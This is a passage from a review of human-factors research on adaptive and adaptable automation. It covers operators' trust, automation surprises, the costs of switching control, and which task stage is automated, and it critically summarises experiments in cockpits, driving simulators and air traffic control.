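Without a table like this to consult, operators rely on their impressions of the machine and of themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied those impressions in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people could run each of three controllers by hand or leave it on automatic. According to Patton's summary, people were less likely to use the automation when they had more confidence in their own control than trust in the machine's.

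In one of four experiments in his thesis, Lee used a statistical model to follow trust, self-confidence and use of the automation over time. Trust and self-confidence, together with each person's standing bias for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, depending on the controller. In a repeat of the experiment with different faults, the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation, so some of the variation came from differences between people that existed before the experiment.

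According to Patton, Victor Riley found in the 1990s that people's confidence influenced their use of automation but did not accurately measure their competence. Riley found no correlation between how accurately people did a task by hand and how much they used the automation, and harder tasks did not lead them to use it more. However, Riley changed many things at once, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one of them.

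Patton found the same lack of correlation in a simpler experiment. Fifty people had to work out which of several ships on a screen was following or hunting their own, and they could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. Those who were less accurate without the aid turned it on about as often as everyone else (the correlation was 0.007).

The evidence on trust is less clear about cause and effect. In the truck experiment, students who never used the alert trusted it less and had more confidence in themselves than those who used it. But the students gave these ratings after choosing whether to use the alert, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit their choice.

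Misplaced confidence is a different problem from overload. A quicker way to turn on the automation wouldn't help operators who wrongly believe they are coping, although it would help those who want the automation but are too busy to engage it.

### Do people ask for less help as they get busier?

The study that comes closest to showing this had only eight participants. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in Morrison's collection, had students do the MATB-like task for 100 minutes. In two 20-minute periods, the students could turn automatic tracking on and off with a joystick button. On average they used it for 23% of the first period (280 seconds) and 14% of the second (168 seconds). Their average fuel error rose from 522 to 1,178 gallons, and they reported having less energy by the end of the session.

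In the first period, the students who managed the fuel worst used the automation most, but in the second, the students with large errors used it little. The researchers concluded that fatigue makes people less able to use optional automation, and that a machine should perhaps turn it on for them when they are tired.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. The increase in fuel error was statistically significant, but the drop in use was not, because individuals varied so much. Everyone completed the two periods in the same order, so fatigue is hard to separate from anything else that changed over the session. The link between poor fuel management and low use could also exist because low use caused the poor fuel management, since people who steered by hand had less attention left for the fuel.

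During one of the two periods, each student could also see a bar graph of the workload for the next two minutes. If people ask too late because they don't see a rush coming, the forecast should have led them to use the automation more. They used it for 197 seconds with the forecast and 252 seconds without it, although this difference was not significant either.

Other experiments found the opposite. When Patton repeated the ship task with 86 people, they turned on the aid in 45% of trials with two ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Their difficulty ratings also rose a lot between two ships and 15, then a little between 15 and 28. So people do ask for more help when they can see that a task is much harder. But the other ships moved only when the participant did, so participants had as much time as they wanted to think about the aid, unlike a pilot in an emergency.

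In 2011, Juergen Sauer and colleagues gave 60 people four hours of training on AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, and then tested them for another four hours in noise and in quiet. Some participants could change the level of automation freely, some were prompted to consider changing it, and some had to make a choice. In all three groups, the automation reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose higher levels when it was noisy. This contradicts any general claim that people under stress forget to ask for help. However, noise differs from having too much to do, and it presumably lasted long enough to make a single change of level worthwhile.

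Requiring operators to choose had marginal advantages over the other two arrangements. Unlike in a forced handoff, they still decide what happens, but they no longer have to notice when it is time to think about automation. Asking pilots for their consent is appealing partly for the same reason.

### Choosing once and leaving it

People who can choose their level of automation tend to find one they like and stay there. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five experiments in which 154 people had up to six levels to choose from. About 95% of them spent more than half their time at one preferred level, usually an intermediate one. Most rarely switched, and when they did, they usually moved only a little way up or down. This saves them from repeatedly deciding, but it also makes adaptable automation close to static automation that they picked themselves,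 because the amount of help doesn't change much with the amount of work.

An experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, suggests what harm this does. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) trained 16 employees to run a simulated chemical plant and tested them on four more days. The operators had to keep seven variables (levels, temperatures and concentrations) within limits. In the adaptable setting, they could hand over any of the plant's four sections to the computer, as long as they also handed over the sections that fed it. In the intermediate setting, the computer proposed each correction and the operator approved or dismissed it.

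The table shows the average number of seconds the plant spent outside its limits in the minute after production restarted with a new customer order and in the minute after a pump fault.

| Setting | After a new order | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

With the adaptable setting, people did nearly as well as the fully automatic plant in normal running, but took much longer to recover from faults than people with manual control. They may have handed over much of the plant and left it that way, but Le Blanc and colleagues did not report how much people delegated in this experiment. In an earlier version with 101 students, people delegated a similar number of actions to the computer in the adaptable and intermediate settings.

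Participants also rated their workload lower in the adaptable setting than in the intermediate or manual ones. The adaptable setting let them make one decision and benefit from it for many minutes, unlike the button in the simplified cockpit. Approving corrections one at a time requires continual decisions.

After a fault, the hard part was taking work back from the automation. An operator who had delegated the affected part of the plant had to realise that a pump was failing, sometimes without explicit warning, and override the automation. As when asking for help, the operator has to notice, judge and act, but may have stopped paying attention because everything was going well.

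### Telling a mistake from a sensible refusal

Not using automation is a mistake only if the help would have been worth more than the effort of getting it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) separates people who don't recognise that they can choose between automatic and manual control from people who misjudge how useful each would be. Someone who weighs the options correctly and declines automation has made neither error. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". Counting how often people turn automation on can't establish disuse, because they may sometimes have been right to leave it off.

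By this standard, the helicopter pilots were probably being sensible. The clearest mistakes were in Patton's ship task with 50 people, who could turn on the aid with a single click. Accuracy was 26% without it and 43% with it, yet people left it off in more than a third of the hardest trials. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everybody did the unaided trials first, but leaving the aid off had no obvious benefit.

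The button experiment is harder to classify. The comparison with their yoked partners suggests that, for people who had the button, the burden of deciding when to ask outweighed the benefit of choosing the moment. If so, those who seldom pressed it may have been responding sensibly to a poor design.

In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people detecting visual and auditory targets did better with an assigned level of automation than when they could pick one of four. People with better control over their attention preferred less automation. The comparison doesn't show whether people did worse when choosing because they chose badly or because choosing distracted them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by interrupting people at busy moments to offer automation that takes no effort to turn on, then comparing how often they accept with how often they ask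 for it unprompted. If they accept readily, the effort of asking was the obstacle. If they refuse help that would improve their performance, they are misjudging its value.

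## What does it cost when the system changes control unasked?

A system that acts unasked can help people who are too busy to turn on the automation or who wrongly believe they are coping. But they have to notice each change, work out what they are now responsible for, and adjust. This burden seems small when the system takes over a demanding task once and keeps it. It is greater when the system hands work to somebody who isn't ready, and probably also when it switches often, though the evidence on frequency is indirect.

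### Authority and predictability

In a 1994 passage that Prinzel quotes, Billings and Woods argued that automation designed around the technology had left people less involved in their tasks and less aware of the situation. They also called adaptive automation, as it then stood, "a potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. A captain remains responsible for the flight even when a computer decides who is flying it.

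Authority over a system is of little use to a pilot who has little idea what the system will do next, and in 1997 Billings listed predictability among the requirements for automation designed around people. A pilot can predict a fixed division of work just by remembering it, but predicting an adaptive system requires knowing the rule for switching and the current state of the trigger, which may be the pilot's own heart rate. Experience also helps less, because the same approach to the same runway could lead to a handover when the pilot is tired but not when the pilot is rested.

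### How a surprise develops

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how automation surprises pilots, drawing on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described incidents with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

These pilots were flying airliners with ordinary automation, which can already change its own mode based on its internal logic, what its sensors detect and how it interprets the pilot's inputs. An adaptive system also takes the pilot's condition into account.

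In an invented example of how a surprise might develop, an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, and the autopilot is due to level off at 10,000 feet.

1. **An unnoticed change.** At 8,000 feet, the system judges that the pilot has too little to do and hands back control of altitude. A light changes colour while the pilot is reading a chart.
2. **A false belief.** The pilot still thinks that the autopilot will level the aircraft off.
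3. **A wrong action.** An air traffic controller asks the pilot to stop at 9,000 feet instead. The pilot enters 9,000 into the autopilot, which would have been correct a minute earlier but now has no effect. This is a mode error.
4. **A late recovery.** The aircraft climbs through 9,000 feet. The pilot notices 12 seconds later, at 9,300 feet, and has to stop the climb before finding out why it continued.

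The light was visible throughout, but Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover such misunderstandings from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft may fly through its target altitude or past the point where it should have started descending. By then there may be little time to recover.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Adaptive automation meets the first condition by definition, so its designers have to rely on training and feedback to prevent surprises.

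Woods and Sarter observed automation surprises directly in full simulations of flights. They report that these surprises happen only occasionally in airline service and usually have no significant consequences, because crews have the skill to recover. However, they contributed significantly to a small number of accidents. Such harm is difficult to measure in a laboratory because a few dozen people working for an hour or two are unlikely to reproduce a rare combination of events.

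### Do people notice the change?

Changes on a screen are easy to miss, even for people who know to look for them. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) asked 16 people to press a key whenever an icon moved on a map while they supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot. They noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working with the drone, and only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing bar elsewhere on the screen. The result suggests that when a system intervenes because people are busy, they are likely to overlook the intervention, although the study tested map icons rather than mode indicators.

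In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Rowan (2023) found that people also miss changes of control. Rowan ran three experiments using a version of the MATB, each with 40 of the school's staff and students. The second and third included automatic steering. In the second, six people misread which mode was in force, so they didn't get the relief the automation should have given them. Rowan then improved the training, but 15 people in the third experiment did not immediately notice that automatic steering had started, despite six visible or audible cues.

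People who don't notice that automation has started waste effort on a task the machine is already doing. Failing to notice that it has stopped is more dangerous, because nobody may be steering. Rowan doesn't report how often that happened.

The third experiment also tested whether a change of control is tiring in itself. Participants worked for 20 minutes without a break. The conditions changed every five minutes, so each person experienced manual and automatic steering with both a light and a heavy load on the other tasks. Rowan measured their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. On average, pupils were wider in the 30 seconds after a change than in the 30 seconds before it. When Rowan compared periods of a minute or more, the difference was not significant.

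Rowan concludes that a change of control can raise workload for up to 30 seconds. This is plausible, but the effect may be shorter, since a strong reaction in the first five seconds would also raise the average for the first 30. The wider pupils also can't be attributed entirely to the steering. Each participant had to experience at least one change in the load from the other tasks to go through all four combinations, and that could have widened their pupils too.

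Rowan also had participants rate their workload every minute, as a percentage of the most they could handle. The tests on these ratings compare manual with automatic steering and light with heavy load, but not the ratings before a change with those after it, so they can't confirm that the change itself raised workload. Performance did not differ significantly between the 30 seconds before a change and the 30 seconds after it, so if the changes made the task harder, people made up for it with extra effort.

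### When linked tasks have different levels of automation

An adaptive system may relieve the operator of one task but leave a related task unchanged. The US Air Force drone studies suggest that this mixture can cause difficulties of its own. In two experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, operators assigned new image requests to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft. Each task had either a low level of automation, at which the operator made more of the selections by hand, or a high level, at which the computer did many of the steps.

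In the first experiment, people finished both tasks faster when the automation levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Participants reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance on several tasks was again better with similar levels. Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors, in which operators act on a false idea of how the automation is set. They warn that raising the automation level of one task to help an overloaded operator could do more harm than good if it causes confusion.

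Mode errors are a reasonable explanation for the slower work, but people may have known how each job was set and still needed a moment to switch from checking the computer's work to doing their own. Recording what people believed about the settings, or which wrong buttons they pressed, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The levels also seem to have stayed the same within each trial, so these experiments tested the mixture of levels that an adaptive system might produce, not the change that produces it. An unexpected change could make the confusion worse, but an adaptive system could also avoid the mixture by changing linked tasks together.

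### Taking the steering and handing it back

A change of control that relieves a busy person is very different from one that gives them more to do. Cabrall, Janssen and De Winter (2018) compared the two in a simulator in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*. Thirty-one people steered a car along a gently curving road at a constant 70 kilometres per hour. Six times per drive, a beep signalled them to change a CD in a player beside the wheel, which meant looking away from the road.

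Each person drove in three ways. In one drive, they did all the steering. In another, they steered until they looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the automation took over as a backup. In the third, the automation steered until they looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then it handed the steering to them.

Carmakers use something like the second arrangement. Cabrall and colleagues looked at 2017 car models that could steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision, and found that they commonly responded to an inattentive driver by returning control. The aim is to discourage people from relying on the automation too much.

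The table gives the share of the drive that was automated and the median result for each of the other measures.

| Measure | Driver steers throughout | Automation takes over when driver looks away | Automation hands back when driver looks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drive automated | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
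| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The backup kept the car closer to the centre of the lane than unaided steering did and reduced workload by 15 points. People did not seem much troubled when the system took over the steering without warning, and 22 of the 31 preferred this arrangement.

Handing back the steering gave the best average lane position but also the largest single errors. The average was good because the automation steered perfectly for three quarters of the drive. But the lane was 5 metres wide, so an error of 3.14 metres put the middle of the car well over the line. The largest errors were significantly greater than with the backup, though not significantly greater than when people steered throughout. The handback therefore may not have made distracted driving more dangerous, but it removed the automation when it would have been most useful.

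It also failed to keep people watching the road. They looked away slightly more than when they did all the steering, perhaps because they relied on the automation even though it was about to stop.

Part of the danger came from the steering wheel, which didn't turn with the simulated car while the automation was steering. If the wheel was off centre when the driver regained control, the car's steering jumped to match it. Woods and Sarter list a late or bumpy transfer of control among the circumstances that can turn a small problem into an accident. A wheel that moved with the automation would have made the transfer smoother, but the driver would still have been looking at a CD player when it happened.

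Drivers looked away from the road more when they had the backup than when they steered throughout, presumably because they trusted it to take over. That was safe in a simulation with perfect automatic steering and no other traffic. On a real road, a system that makes distraction safer by taking over may also make drivers more distracted, and they would then depend on it working every time.

### Why frequent switching creates work

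Each change of control takes some attention, no matter how long the new arrangement lasts, but automation gives more relief the longer it is on. The same total time under automation therefore helps less if the system splits it into many short periods.

Suppose, as before, that steering takes up 60% of a pilot's attention. Each time the automation turns on, the pilot spends two seconds noticing and checking it, and each time it turns off, four seconds getting back into the steering. If the automation is on for *T* seconds in total, divided into *N* spells, then

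attention saved = 0.6*T* − 6*N*

in seconds of full attention. The table shows the result for five minutes of automation.

| How the five minutes are divided | Attention freed | Spent on changes | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spell of 5 minutes | 180 s | 6 s | 174 s |
| 10 spells of 30 seconds | 180 s | 60 s | 120 s |
| 30 spells of 10 seconds | 180 s | 180 s | 0 s |

The brain-driven system in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues switched at about the fastest of these rates. Nobody in that experiment steered by hand throughout, so it is unclear whether such short spells of automation saved any effort.

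The possibility of a change also creates work, even if none happens. A pilot who knows the system may hand back the steering at any moment has to keep checking who is in control. One complaint Woods and Sarter collected was that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in". They also point out that the work of dealing with a computer tends to increase at the busiest times, since unusual or fast-moving situations require more monitoring and communication. An adaptive system that responds to workload tends to make its changes at those times.

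A badly chosen trigger can make a system switch back and forth needlessly. Suppose the system takes over the steering when workload rises above 70 on some scale and gives it back when workload falls below 70, and that steering accounts for 20 of those points. A pilot at 75 loses the steering and drops to 55, so the system gives it back, which returns the pilot to 75. To prevent this, the system should return the steering only when workload is below 50, so that the pilot stays under 70 with the steering added. In general, the gap between the two thresholds should be at least as large as the workload of the task being transferred.

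Cabrall and colleagues built in a similar delay. Their backup took over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and gave the steering back only after the driver had spent 4.5 seconds looking at the road without another long glance away. Such delays can also miss distracted drivers. Some drivers looked back and forth so quickly that the backup never came on, although they were changing the CD like the others.

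Operators may also experience very different amounts of switching with the same system. In the Air Force's experiments with performance-based automation, Ruff and Calhoun report that the number and timing of changes varied considerably, both between people and for the same person. A designer who tests a system on a few operators may therefore not know how often it will interrupt others. None of these experiments varied the number of changes while keeping the total amount of automation the same, so the size of the penalty for frequent switching remains unknown.

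### Evidence that an unrequested change can help

The main experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is often treated as the more encouraging evidence, because awareness improved when the system stepped in. Sixteen new participants supervised the drone and the ground robot in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets from the drone, and they had to deal with seven stops by the robot. They also had to answer radio calls and questions about the situation, and notice when icons moved on the map.

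In some missions, people did everything themselves. In the static condition, a program began identifying the drone's targets halfway through, regardless of the person's performance. This condition would not count as static under a stricter definition, because the division of work changed once. In the adaptive condition, the program started at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. A spoken and written message announced the change, and the program stayed on until the end.

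These are the results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which people rated once at the end.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both static and adaptive automation were much better than none. People noticed significantly more icon moves and reported a significantly lower workload with adaptive automation than with static automation, though the difference in their answers to the questions could easily be due to chance. These participants seem to have found it a relief when automation responded to their performance, unlike the people in the life-support experiment who reported more anxiety.

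The comparison with manual control is good evidence that an unrequested change can help. When the system took over target identification, people had more attention for the map and the radio, and any disruption from the change was small by comparison.

The advantage over static automation is harder to explain, because the two conditions were nearly identical in practice. Each person did four adaptive missions, and the program came on in 60 of the 64. In the missions with more demanding radio calls, it came on for everybody, at the same point as in the static condition. Better timing therefore can't explain the advantage.

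Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that adaptive automation is better because it responds to individuals. They note that in the first set of easier missions, the 13 people who received help caught up with the three who had done well enough not to need it. But this doesn't show that withholding help from those three was useful, and three people are too few to establish that the groups ended up equal. Participants might have tried harder if they knew that the program depended on their performance, but the researchers don't report telling them so. The study had only 16 participants, so the difference from static automation needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

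The experiment also does not refute the objection about unpredictability, because it lacked most of the conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with surprises. The program started at most once per mission, always at the halfway point, and never returned the task to the participant. Participants had trained with it and received a message when it started.

### When the relief is worth the disruption

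A single change that removes a lot of work for several minutes is probably worthwhile. In Rowan's third experiment, people rated their workload at 37% of their maximum with automatic steering and 51% with manual steering. Even if the change raised their effort for 30 seconds, they still had four and a half minutes of easier work before the next change. If the automation had lasted only 20 seconds, it might have ended before they adjusted to it.

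The disruption from an unrequested change can also be smaller than the effort of asking for one, as the much lower workload of the yoked partners in the button experiment suggests. Neither Rowan nor Cabrall and colleagues tested changes that people started themselves, so some of the disruption they found may come from any change of control, requested or not.

A system needs a stronger justification for handing work back to a person unasked than for taking it away, because the person has to be looking, know what the system was doing and have time to take over. If the system hands work back because the person is inattentive, at least one of these conditions is probably not met.

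The average benefit is a poor guide where a single mistake could be disastrous. The car that handed back the steering stayed closest to the centre of its lane on average, but it also had the largest single deviation. For a task like steering, designers should compare how long people take to notice a change of control they missed with how long they have before it causes harm. If people can take longer to notice than they have, a lower workload the rest of the time doesn't make the change safe.

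## Does it matter which part of the task changes hands?

Many of the experiments so far switched steering between a person and a machine. Steering is fairly easy to take back, because the driver or pilot can see where the vehicle is and correct it. In jobs that involve more thought, a system could take over the looking, reasoning, choosing or acting. People seem to adapt best when the system takes over and returns the looking or the acting. However, the evidence comes from small groups, and the aids differed in more than which stage of the task they took over.

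### One conflict, four kinds of help

Suppose a jet flying at 240 knots is 20 nautical miles from a runway, and a private plane flying at 120 knots is 10 nautical miles from it. Both will arrive in five minutes. The air traffic controller has to find the two aircraft and read their speeds and destinations, work out that they will arrive together, choose which one to delay, and send the instruction. When the controller is busy, an adaptive system could take over any of these stages and return it later.

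| Stage | What the system does | What the controller has to do when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows each aircraft's speed, position and runway | Look up these facts again |
| Analysis | Warns that the two aircraft will arrive together | Compare the aircraft to find the next conflict |
| Decision | Recommends that the private plane circle until the jet has landed | Work out why the plane is circling and when to bring it in |
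| Action | Sends the instruction to the pilot | Find out which instructions the system has sent, and send the rest |

A controller who gets help gathering information still does all the reasoning, so their picture of the traffic should stay up to date. When the help is with analysis or decisions, the controller can either check the machine's conclusion, which may save little effort, or accept it, which leaves them with no reasoning of their own to continue from when the help stops. Automating the action saves time without replacing any of the controller's reasoning, as long as they know what the system has sent.

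But a computer may save the most work by taking over analysis. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and a busy controller can't keep checking all of them.

### Levels that are also stages

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) defines ten levels of automation by who does each of four jobs. These are five of the levels.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Implementing it |
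|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Supervisory control is a higher level of automation than batch processing, but it also automates different stages of the task. If people do better with one than the other, either difference could be the reason.

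In the 1997 experiment, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and there were too many for anyone to eliminate them all. The students eliminated the most when the computer helped to carry out plans they had made themselves, and fewer when it also helped to generate the plans. Whether the person or the computer chose between the plans made no significant difference. Reading a suggested plan and comparing it with one's own takes time, which matters a lot in a task that rewards speed.

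In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected the option, even though this barely improved performance.

*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) then tested whether the level of automation matters more than how long it is on. Low, intermediate or high automation alternated with manual control and was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. People also had to monitor a gauge. The experiment in Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, involved 30 people and the five levels in the table. It appears to be the same experiment.

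The level of automation had the larger effect on awareness and main-task performance. People performed best with low automation. Intermediate levels improved awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. Johnson (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance, but overlooks that people did best at the low level.

The share of time under automation had the larger effect on workload and on the gauge task. People monitored the gauge better when the main task was automated for longer, presumably because they had more time to look at it.

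The effect of the automation level depended on how long the automation was on. Low automation gave the best performance overall, but not when it was on for the longest share of the time. A designer therefore can't choose the best level and the best duration separately and expect to get the best combination.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about adaptive automation. The changes followed a preset schedule, so it tested how much automation people had, not whether the automation came when they needed it. Also, if the low level was batch processing, as the dissertation suggests, its advantage may come from automating the action stage rather than from automating less.

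### Automating one stage at a time

Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues tested the stages separately in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (2002). This NASA report appears to describe the experiment they published in a journal in 2005.

Forty students, in five groups of eight, did a simplified air traffic control task. They could see only a small part of the radar screen at a time, through a movable window. To clear an aircraft for landing, they had to find it, click on it to open a communication link, wait about seven seconds and click again to issue the clearance, which took another 23 seconds. They also had to keep a gauge's pointer within limits.

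One group had no automation. Each of the others had help with one stage:

- **Gathering information:** the computer moved the window around the screen and could lock on to any aircraft it found.
- **Analysis:** a table listed every aircraft with its speed, its distance and any risk of collision.
- **Decision:** a table ranked the aircraft by how urgently they needed attention, but left out their speeds and distances.
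- **Action:** the computer issued the clearance by itself after the first click.

The automation came on when a student's gauge score fell one standard deviation below their training average, and went off when the score rose one standard deviation above it. The students got no warning. An experimenter listened through a hidden earpiece for a beep from the gauge computer, then switched the automation on or off by hand.

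While the automation was on, students did significantly better on the gauge with automated gathering or action than with automated analysis. They also seemed to clear the largest share of aircraft with automated action, but the difference between the stages was not significant by the usual standard. In the second of two 20-minute trials, the students with automated action did better than the manual group even while working by hand. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

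The trigger also depended on the analysis table freeing some attention for the gauge, but students did worse on the gauge with the table than without it. If a student fell behind, the table appeared, and reading it took attention away from the gauge. The student then had little chance of reaching the score that would remove the table. A system that turns on an aid when workload is high can get stuck with the aid on if the aid doesn't reduce workload.

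These results don't establish that the tables were poor aids. In pilot tests, people with either table could clear every aircraft when there were fewer, so the researchers gave the groups with tables six aircraft at a time and the groups with automated gathering or action five. The score was the percentage of aircraft cleared, so someone able to clear five would score 100% out of five but 83% out of six. The extra aircraft may also have left less attention for the gauge. The adjustment made the groups' workloads more similar, but it removed some of the advantage the tables would otherwise have had.

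### What happens to awareness

Four years later, *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing* (Kaber, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reported two experiments with a more realistic simulation. A pilot study with eight people found no significant differences in awareness, and another eight people took part in the main experiment. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) appears to give a fuller account of the main experiment.

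The simulation had two airports with two runways each, and controllers could slow, hold or redirect aircraft. To help gather information, a line swept around the radar screen and briefly showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination. For analysis, a table listed similar facts and showed which aircraft were in conflict. The decision aid recommended how to resolve each conflict. For the action stage, a simulated control tower took over every aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the screen's centre. A gauge task again triggered the changes.

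The researchers stopped each trial three times to test participants' awareness. They thought the usual test might miss differences because controllers concentrate on the aircraft that matter most at that moment. So they picked the three most important aircraft, showed participants where those aircraft were, and asked nine questions about each.

People answered the questions about perception significantly better with automated gathering than with any other arrangement, including manual control. But the analysis table gave many of the same facts, so the difference may have more to do with where people had to look. The sweeping line put the information next to the aircraft, while people had to look away from the aircraft to read the table. Perry and colleagues also suspect that demanding displays contributed to the lower scores.

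The evidence for this result is weaker than its significance level (p = 0.005) suggests. Judging by the reported statistics, the analysis appears to have counted each of about 240 pauses as a separate observation, but the pauses came from only eight people. A few people who found the sweeping line especially helpful could have strongly affected the result.

The results for performance changed when the automation went off, as the table shows. A better gauge score suggests a lower workload.

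| Measure | While the automation was on | In the manual periods |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landed | Fewer with analysis than with any other aid | More with gathering or analysis than with decision or action |
| Gauge score | Better with action than with analysis or decision | Better with decision than with gathering, action or no automation |

Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had relied on recommendations needed time to readjust to finding conflicts themselves. They also suggest that following the recommendations left fewer problems to deal with afterwards, which would explain the better gauge scores. Alternatively, people who were used to recommendations may have paid less attention to the aircraft and more to the gauge.

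The number of landings is also hard to interpret because the decision aid stayed on longer than the others, which gave people more time to land aircraft. People had more conflicts with the decision aid than with the analysis table, perhaps because they waited for a recommendation instead of looking ahead. Judging an aid only by what happens while it is on can therefore be misleading.

*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a thesis on unreliable automation, gives some support to the argument that people lose track of the traffic when a machine does their reasoning. When the automation was unreliable, people took longer to notice an upcoming collision if it had been helping with later stages than if it had only been gathering information. The delay was linked to poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations. An adaptive system that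 withdraws an aid without notice could cause the same problem, even if the aid never makes a mistake.

### Matching the help to the task

Neither automating information gathering nor automating action can be the best choice for every task. According to Christopher Wickens's theory, people have somewhat separate mental resources for seeing, hearing and acting. If a task mostly taxes vision, help with looking should be more useful than help with moving.

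*Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012) tested this idea with a simulated ground robot. Sixty students drove the robot along a route, watched its video feed for enemies, and watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. For 31 of them, a sound signalled that the map had changed, but not how. For the other 29, a computer drove the robot.

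Each student did two 24-minute missions with the aid always on (static automation) and two in which it came on when the map task became harder and went off when the task became easier (adaptive automation). These average results come from Taylor and colleagues' 2013 journal article. Heart-rate variability is given as the change from rest, and a lower value suggests a higher workload.

| Measure | Alert, static | Alert, adaptive | Driving aid, static | Driving aid, adaptive |
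|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified | 59.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Threats detected | 71.6% | 77.2% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Heart-rate variability | −2.1 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 11.2 |

Students with the alert identified significantly more map changes than students with the driving aid. But they also reported more effort and time pressure, perhaps because each sound made them aware of a change they might otherwise have missed, which gave them more to do.

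Taylor and colleagues argue that this contradicts the general advice to automate information gathering or action. But an alert is a way of gathering information, so the result contradicts only the advice to automate action. The measure also favoured the alert, which directly supported the map task. They reported no score for the task that the driving aid supported.

Students identified slightly fewer map changes with the adaptive driving aid than with the static one, but they detected slightly more threats and rated their workload slightly lower. Only the heart measurements indicated a higher workload, and the extra driving alone could have raised it, because students had to drive for half of each adaptive mission and for none of each static mission. These results don't support Taylor's claim that the adaptive aid was "clearly detrimental" because it raised workload and lowered performance.

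The schedule is an even bigger problem. The researchers delayed each change in the aid by three minutes to imitate a system that takes time to recognise overload. This is the schedule for one of the adaptive missions.

| Minutes | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–9 | 9–12 | 12–15 | 15–18 | 18–21 | 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Low | High | High | Low | Low | High | High | Low |
| Aid | Off | Off | On | On | Off | Off | On | On |

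In each adaptive mission, the aid was on for six of the 12 busy minutes and six of the 12 quiet ones. Because of the delay, help didn't match demand overall, so the experiment can't show whether well-timed help with driving would be harmful. It does show how a slow trigger can defeat the purpose of an adaptive system when demand changes every few minutes.

### Does the stage explain why studies disagree?

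Experiments that compare adaptive with adaptable automation usually have both systems automate the same stage of the task, so the stage can't explain the difference between them. In the simplified cockpit, for example, both systems took over the steering.

The stage being automated could still explain why the experiments had different results. Having to choose when to automate raised workload in the cockpit. It did not raise workload compared with event-triggered automation in the life-support system, where the automation could also help with diagnosis. Someone diagnosing a fault is already considering what they know and don't know, so deciding whether to ask for help may take little extra effort. But the differences in pace and training could explain the results equally well.

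Comparing results from separate studies can be misleading if the studies automate different parts of the task. Suppose most experiments on adaptive automation automate steering, while most on adaptable automation automate diagnosis. If automation helps more with steering, adaptive automation will appear to improve performance more, even if it makes no difference whether the system or the operator starts the change.

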